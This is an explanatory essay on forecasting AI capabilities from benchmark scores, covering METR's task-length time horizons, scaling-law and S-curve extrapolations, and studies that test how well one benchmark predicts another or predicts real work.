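The logarithm makes progress visible in models that still fail nearly every problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute halves the average negative natural log of the pass rate. A model that passes 5% of the time on every problem has a value of 3.0. After three tenfold increases, the value is about 0.37, or a pass rate of 69%.

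OpenAI recorded its forecast before GPT-4 had finished training, and GPT-4's result fell almost exactly on the predicted curve. The published chart covers only the 23 problems in one of OpenAI's six difficulty groups. OpenAI describes its forecasts for the other groups as nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method can't use a problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

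The same report describes a trend that reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, "hindsight neglect", the model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. For example, Ann accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. Taking the bet was a bad decision, but larger models were more likely to judge it by the result and call it a good one. GPT-4 got nearly all the questions right, although anyone who extended the trend would have expected it to do very badly.

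### Scores plotted against loss

In 2020 the researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's scores on more than 20 benchmarks. He plotted them against loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers add parameters and training text, so it gives a common scale for models of different sizes.

A score can't rise above the maximum, and a model that guesses still scores at chance. Finnveden therefore rescaled each score so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant his guess at the best possible result, and fitted an S-shaped curve. A standard curve of this kind is

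s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where s is the rescaled score, x increases as loss falls, m is the point at which the score reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. Scores rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

By 2023 Finnveden was using a newer formula for the part of the loss that more training can remove:

loss = 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × T^(−0.28),

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens in the training text. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, gets 0.23. Leaked figures for its successor PaLM-2, 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, give 0.17. The smaller model should therefore predict text better, because it trained on much more of it.

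Finnveden then checked GPT-4 against the curves. It did better than expected on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. It did worse than expected on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and on DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic. It matched the curve on HellaSwag, which is about everyday events. Its average across the four was on trend. Finnveden had expected GPT-4 to beat the trend because of better algorithms and fine-tuning, so he thought it might have slightly underperformed.

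This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of Finnveden's benchmarks, and most were near saturation. He had to rely on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute. He had also added PaLM's scores to the curves, so the check didn't test the 2020 forecast alone.

David Owen tested the method on more data in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He took 36 models of different sizes from 11 families, fitted curves to the scores of the weaker ones and compared the extrapolations with the scores of the stronger ones. Across a tenfold increase in compute, forecasts of overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two large collections of tasks, missed by about 6 percentage points on average. Errors were below 10% on more than half of the individual tasks but far larger on some, particularly multiple-choice tasks.

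Aggregate scores are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the forecasts for 20 tasks each miss by about 10 points, independently of one another, the forecast of the average misses by about 10/√20, or 2.2 points. The benefit is smaller in practice, since a model that beats the trend on one task will often beat it on similar ones.

Owen's method also needs some progress to extrapolate from. The smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic or unscramble words, but scores rose steeply in the larger versions. A curve fitted only to the smaller versions' scores would not have predicted the rise.

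All these checks used the same tasks for the forecast and the result. Finnveden asked the broader question of when AI could do most economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. A language researcher objected in 2020 that the benchmarks were a poor guide to that, citing journalism as an example. People had trouble telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones, but a reporter also has to decide what is newsworthy, find sources and judge whether to trust them.

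### Measuring models by the length of a task

METR, which ran the studies of developers and maintainers described earlier, measures models in units that seem closer to work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

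The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. METR pays skilled professionals to do them and measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The professionals don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

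METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In the model that METR (2026) describes, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

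The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over quite different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### One year of growth

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that rate continues, the horizon after t months is

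h = h₀ × 2^(t/D),

where h₀ is the starting horizon and D is the doubling time in months. METR also thought that doubling might have sped up to every four months in 2024, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) recalls.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. The table projects that horizon forward one year at four growth rates and compares the results with the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

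| Basis for the forecast | Doubling time (months) | Horizon in February 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from 2019, published in March 2025 | 7 | 3.3 |
| Possible faster trend, also published in 2025 | 4 | 8 |
| Revised tasks, models since 2023 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Revised tasks, models since 2024 | 2.9 | 17 |
| **Measured for Claude Opus 4.6** | | **12** |

The forecast from the headline trend was too low by a factor of 3.6, and the forecast from the four-month rate was too low by a factor of 1.5. Only those two rates were available early in 2025. The last two rates come from a January 2026 revision that included models from most of 2025. METR had been confident only that growth was between one and four doublings a year. Going from 1 hour to 12 is 3.6 doublings, near the top of that range.

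The measured 12 hours is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though even the low end is above 3.3 hours. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

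METR's January revision, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR had usable timings of people completing only five of those 31, so the other times are estimates.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed between the two versions, from 56 to 60 minutes, but GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. These changes shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, though part of the drop arose because the two versions covered slightly different sets of models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models measured on both versions and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Forecasters who used old-version hours therefore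 can't score their forecasts exactly against new-version results.

Doubling times are nevertheless more reliable than horizons. If every human time in the test were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be twice as long too, but the growth rate would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for errors in the human times. Each changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

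An error that varies with task length would be more serious. If METR used more capable people for the harder tasks, those tasks would appear shorter than they are, and growth would appear too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any model would have by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end, and she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. She put the chance of more than about 40 hours at one in five.

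By 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered that forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that models would fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and she now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours.

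By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Its *Progress Report* (2026) described even the revised set as nearly saturated, and from May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling every 3.6 months.

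If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled 5.3 times between February 2025 and GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, or once every 3.6 months, which matches the reported rate. With a seven-month doubling time, it would have reached 40 hours in March 2028. The latest estimate is above Cotra's January median and below her March guess, though newer models may have longer horizons.

METR's original post forecast that agents would be able to do "a wide range of week-long tasks" if the trend continued for another two to four years. Leading models could do week-long software tasks with clear goals after about a year and a half. It is less clear whether they can do a wide range of week-long tasks.

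### The case for a slowing curve

The early part of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, so past data can't rule out a coming slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Their curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to level off.

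They also proposed a model to explain this, in which a system's ability is the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason at length. Each follows its own S-curve. The second took off as the first slowed, so ability kept growing quickly. Exponential growth would continue only if a third breakthrough arrived before reasoning levelled off too.

The simpler of their two curves soon proved too low. It was steepest around June 2025, when newly released models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes. An S-curve of this kind is at half its maximum at its steepest point, so this one would level off at about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 289 minutes on the same version of the test, but their data didn't include it. Eleven days after the date on their paper, METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. It corrected that estimate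 to about 12 hours in March.

The S-curve had fitted the earlier data better, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, which makes the few longest horizons count most, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two figures hard to compare. They also say they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible. Their main claim, that forecasts of this growth are fragile, doesn't depend on the June date.

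The two-technology model has held up longer because it put the steepest point for reasoning in June 2026. Other forecasters also expected growth to return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027. They argued that companies had gained quickly by devoting a larger share of their computing to reinforcement learning, and that this share couldn't keep rising so fast.

No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this fully because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

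A time horizon can also grow steadily in hours while the difficulty of the tasks rises unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They accept the exponential growth in hours, but they estimated from the results how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed 30 minutes before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the small differences in difficulty below that point can't explain the rapid growth since then.

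Something similar could happen with very long tasks. Cotra points out that a month-long software project splits naturally into parts that different people can work on, unlike the debugging of one failing test. A model that reliably did 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing them up. She doubts this would work completely, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project. If it did work for many projects, horizons would jump from weeks to years, and the old doubling time would be useless as a forecast.

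### Horizons on other kinds of work

The forecasts and results so far concern the kind of task in METR's test. In a 2025 study, METR applied the method to other fields, such as self-driving and using a computer through its ordinary interface, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

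The estimated time horizon can differ even between sets of technical tasks. By early 2026, horizons estimated from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's. The WeirdML horizons were doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's rate.

If horizons double every four months, a field with horizons a tenth as long as those in software is about 13 months behind, and one with horizons a thousandth as long is 40 months behind. These delays assume that the other field improves at the same rate as software. That assumption is least certain where a program can't grade the work, because companies improve their models partly by rewarding correct results, which is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

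METR's November update included tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and many human researchers may also fail to design an evaluation that meets the staff's standard.

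Company data also suggest that horizons are much shorter in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal research tasks. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is a delay of 20 months at the four-month rate. The delay would be longer if OpenAI's internal horizon kept growing at its pace from June to October, which was much slower than the extrapolation implied.

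The size of Naam's gap is uncertain. He estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so some of the gap could be conversion error, and the companies' tasks differed from METR's and from each other's. The difference in growth between June and October is based on only a few months of data, but it matters more for forecasting than the gap's size, because waiting for newer models closes a gap only if it isn't widening.

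## Predicting one benchmark from others

The cases so far can't show how often scores mislead, so some researchers have tested predictions more systematically. They collect a large table of models' benchmark scores, hide some of them, predict those from the rest and measure the errors. Easily predicted scores then count as much as surprising ones.

### Observational scaling laws

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding score from a series of smaller models it had trained, but few researchers can afford to train such a series. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, used existing models instead.

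They began with a table of 77 models and their scores on eight standard benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one of these usually do well on the others, so a few numbers can summarise most of the table. They condensed it using principal component analysis, a standard method that replaces the eight scores with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum gives every benchmark a positive weight and captures nearly 80% of the variation, so it works as a measure of general ability. The next two mostly reflect mathematics and programming, and bring the total to about 97%.

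The last step links these sums to the new task. If a model's three sums are S₁, S₂ and S₃, its predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃))).

This is the same kind of S-curve that other forecasters have fitted to training compute. The researchers fit α and the three βs to the weaker models' scores on the new task, and can then predict a stronger model's score from its results on the standard benchmarks, without knowing how much compute its maker used. They estimate the conversion between the tests from other models, so they don't need to assume that a model will score the same on both. One could do much the same with the lines that link ImageNet to newer sets of photographs.

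Ruan and colleagues tried this on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. The table compares the errors of their predictions for stronger models with the errors of curves based on training compute. Each figure is a root mean squared error, in points out of 100.

| Task | Error using training compute | Error using other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
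| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Compute was a worse predictor, probably because some developers build much more capable models with the same amount of it. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, before some of the test models existed. Four months later they checked the formulas on 20 newer models, including the largest version of Llama 3.1, and found that the predictions held up.

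Predicting how models would do as agents was more ambitious, because an agent takes many actions in sequence, while the standard benchmarks mostly ask for one answer. The researchers used two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and hid the results of the top tenth of models, which all scored at least ten points above the rest. On AgentBench, where the hidden models were GPT-4 and Claude 2, the predictions were off by about 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, where only GPT-4 was hidden, the prediction was off by 6. HumanEval, the Python test, had the most weight in both formulas.

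So weaker models and simple tests were enough to forecast GPT-4's results on a different task type quite accurately. But that conclusion depends on three hidden scores, too few to estimate how large the error usually is.

### Back-tests and a forecast for 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), tested several methods on the same data. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted curves to the earliest group and predicted the scores of the second. They then used the first two groups to predict the third, and the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the average error across six benchmarks.

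| What they predicted from | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| General ability, estimated from the other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Its ratings predicted benchmark scores nearly as well as other benchmarks did, although voters don't have an answer key.

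Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best score at a future date by extending the trend in the leading models' Arena ratings and converting the result into a benchmark score. In back-tests the method was off by 9.5 points on average, though some test periods lasted only two months. In early 2025 they used it to forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by January 2026.

The top score in February 2026 was 80.9%, so the forecast was about six points too high. The team had thought its forecast might be too low, because its method did not account for reasoning models. Part of the error may come from the benchmark. The team fitted its curve on the assumption that a score of 100% was possible, but OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 16% of the problems.

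The harness mattered more than the choice of method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. The team therefore made a separate forecast of 54% for models with a simple harness.

### How few numbers describe a model

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) built a larger and messier table from published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Companies choose which results to report, so only 23.3% of the cells had a score. Their program, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores. It starts from how hard the benchmark is and how good the model is overall, then adjusts that estimate using two more numbers for each model and two for each benchmark.

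Predictions were best with two dimensions and got worse when more were added. The first dimension is general ability. The second runs from coding and long documents at one end to web search and contest mathematics at the other.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. On a given published benchmark, it put 16.2% of pairs of models in the wrong order, and 7.9% of those whose true scores were at least five points apart. These error rates are about as close as the research comes to a general failure rate for rank forecasts.

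Forecasters have less data on a newly released model. To simulate this, the researchers predicted scores for 27 models using only data from models released earlier and a few of each model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last two figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because they count the known scores as predictions with no error. If a model has 25 published scores and ten are known, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest of the 15 actual prediction errors. The 4.6-point figure doesn't have this problem, so it is a better guide to the method's accuracy.

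Even a single number per model can describe a table of scores fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models a capability C and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty D and a slope a, and fitted

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Under the formula, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. It had been fitted to those same scores, so this is weaker evidence than predicting hidden ones. Claude models did better than the formula implied on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies concentrate on different skills.

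They also used the capability number to predict METR's time horizons, which were not in their table. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. SWE-bench Verified alone did worse than guessing the average, although METR's tasks also involve a lot of software work. Some of these comparisons used very few models, but they suggest that a forecaster should combine many benchmarks instead of relying on the one that looks most like the task.

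### Whether benchmarks of paid work add anything

If general ability predicts so much, a benchmark with an impressive name may add little. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined four benchmarks meant to represent professional work or tool use, including GDPval. The data came from a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations, where the same model can appear more than once with different settings. Only 96 had scores on all of the study's 12 benchmarks.

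Two tests of validity gave different results. In the structural test, the four economic benchmarks did not vary together beyond what general ability explains. In the predictive test, which hid one economic benchmark at a time, three factors predicted the hidden benchmark slightly better than a plain average of the other 11 did, explaining 81% of the variation rather than 77%. This advantage appeared with linear methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which made larger errors overall.

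These answers are compatible. With 96 configurations, the structural test detects a separate group of benchmarks only if the group is very distinct, while a small gain in accuracy is enough to pass the predictive test. The three factors also helped at least as much with the eight other benchmarks, so the gain isn't evidence of a special economic skill. Neither test shows whether the unexplained fifth of the variation is a real difference in professional ability or noise.

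Zhu's results also suggest caution about high correlations in general. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the economic scores. Benchmarks therefore look very good at predicting one another in a table that covers several years. But a buyer usually chooses between models released within the same few months, and this trend helps much less with that choice.

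### New kinds of model

BenchPress works by finding similar models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos concede that it can't reliably predict scores for a model with no close neighbour in the table. Its error varied about 40-fold between the easiest and hardest models to predict. Its predictions got worse when the researchers removed every model whose scores correlated almost perfectly with the target's, and also when they used only the oldest third of models to predict the newest third.

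Predicting one benchmark from others went badly wrong when reasoning models arrived. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether saturated tests are still useful if someone reads how the models reached their answers. The researchers, from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups, selected items that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. An AI judge then compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how well newer models would do on harder items.

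For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 5.3 compared with a forecast from the saturated scores alone. That forecast was a weak baseline, though. With every score at the ceiling, it amounted to assuming that each new model was as able as the average older one, which is usually an underestimate.

The method failed on the first reasoning models. The researchers calibrated it on models from late 2024 and used it to predict the mathematical ability of models from early 2025. The mean squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The predictions were too low for all five reasoning models, at a time when ability was rising sharply. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error for these models to 3.37. The way a solution was written no longer had the same relationship to ability.

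### Shared subject and shared format

BenchPress's predictions remained about as accurate when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all the benchmarks in the target's category. The same information was available from benchmarks on other subjects, although one would expect a mathematics test to be the best predictor of another mathematics test.

Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's format can matter more than its subject. They compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests) to see what made two of them rank models similarly. Sharing a scoring format had twice the effect of sharing a subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped benchmarks only by whether an AI model graded them, sharing a subject no longer made rankings more similar. A multiple-choice test of refusal, for example, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests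 than like refusal tests with written answers.

A benchmark's name can therefore be a poor guide to what it predicts. One item in BBQ, a test of social bias, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. They report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish for a new model, so a buyer could easily mistake better reasoning for less bias.

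### Common sense and a contest for agents

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether benchmarks of common sense predict performance on tasks that need it. They ran 23 open models on four well-known benchmarks, revised versions of those four, and eight other tasks, including recognising sarcasm and interpreting indirect requests.

A model that is good at everything will do well on both a benchmark and a later task, even if the benchmark doesn't measure common sense. The researchers therefore adjusted for each model's size, family and scores on three unrelated tests. After that, none of the correlations between benchmarks and tasks was statistically significant.

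There may still be a link, since 23 models are too few to detect a moderate one after so many adjustments, and one of the tasks had only 31 questions. In a separate check, the researchers left out one family of models at a time and tried to predict its results. Adding the commonsense scores raised the share of variation explained from nothing to 48% on a task about characters with mistaken beliefs, and from 4% to 45% on a task about the physical consequences of actions. On sarcasm and one other social task, no version of the prediction was better than guessing the average.

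Across the eight tasks taken together, the benchmarks were nearly useless for choosing a model. A model's rank on a task differed from its rank on a benchmark by six places on average. Unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by an average of 7.7 places.

Removing or rewording faulty benchmark questions didn't improve predictions of the tasks either. The original WinoGrande pronoun test correlated at 0.88 with the task about mistaken beliefs, while its reworded version correlated at only 0.35.

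The link between two rankings was even weaker in a contest for AI agents. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports each team's public score and its score from a hidden evaluation. In the planning track, the two scores were positively related, though at least one team moved six places between the rankings. In the execution track, the rank correlation was −0.13, and the largest move was eight places.

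The organisers conclude that the public execution scores were essentially uninformative, but the evidence is weak. They report a correlation of −0.13 with a p-value of 0.71, which implies only ten or eleven teams. With so few teams, the result is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.5. The contest is a good reason to keep a hidden test, but it doesn't provide enough data to estimate reliably how often public rankings fail.

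### From hidden benchmarks to a clinic or court

All of these studies check their predictions against another test, and many of their design choices keep the two tests alike. Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model. Gevers and Daelemans scored the benchmarks and the later tasks in the same way, using the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. Even the agent tasks had fixed goals and automatic scoring.

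The differences that these studies avoid may decide the result in a clinic. BenchPress might well have predicted GPT-4o's score on a medical exam to within a few points, but that prediction would not have shown that members of the public who used GPT-4o would do no better than people with a search engine. A court filing with one invented case can fail completely, however good the rest is. Zhu says that neither of his tests settles how well scores predict real professional work.

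The same methods could in principle predict how models perform at work, but they would first need a table of such results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept a benchmark only if at least eight models had scores on it. The British study of patients tested only three models, and METR's study of maintainers tested only five.

The Kenyan trial tested only one model, GPT-4o, and its results were published two years after that model came out. Unless clinics ran many trials at the same time, most of the models would be obsolete by the time there were results for eight of them. BenchPress was less accurate when it had only old models to learn from, so a table of old clinical results would probably be a poor guide to the models hospitals were then considering.
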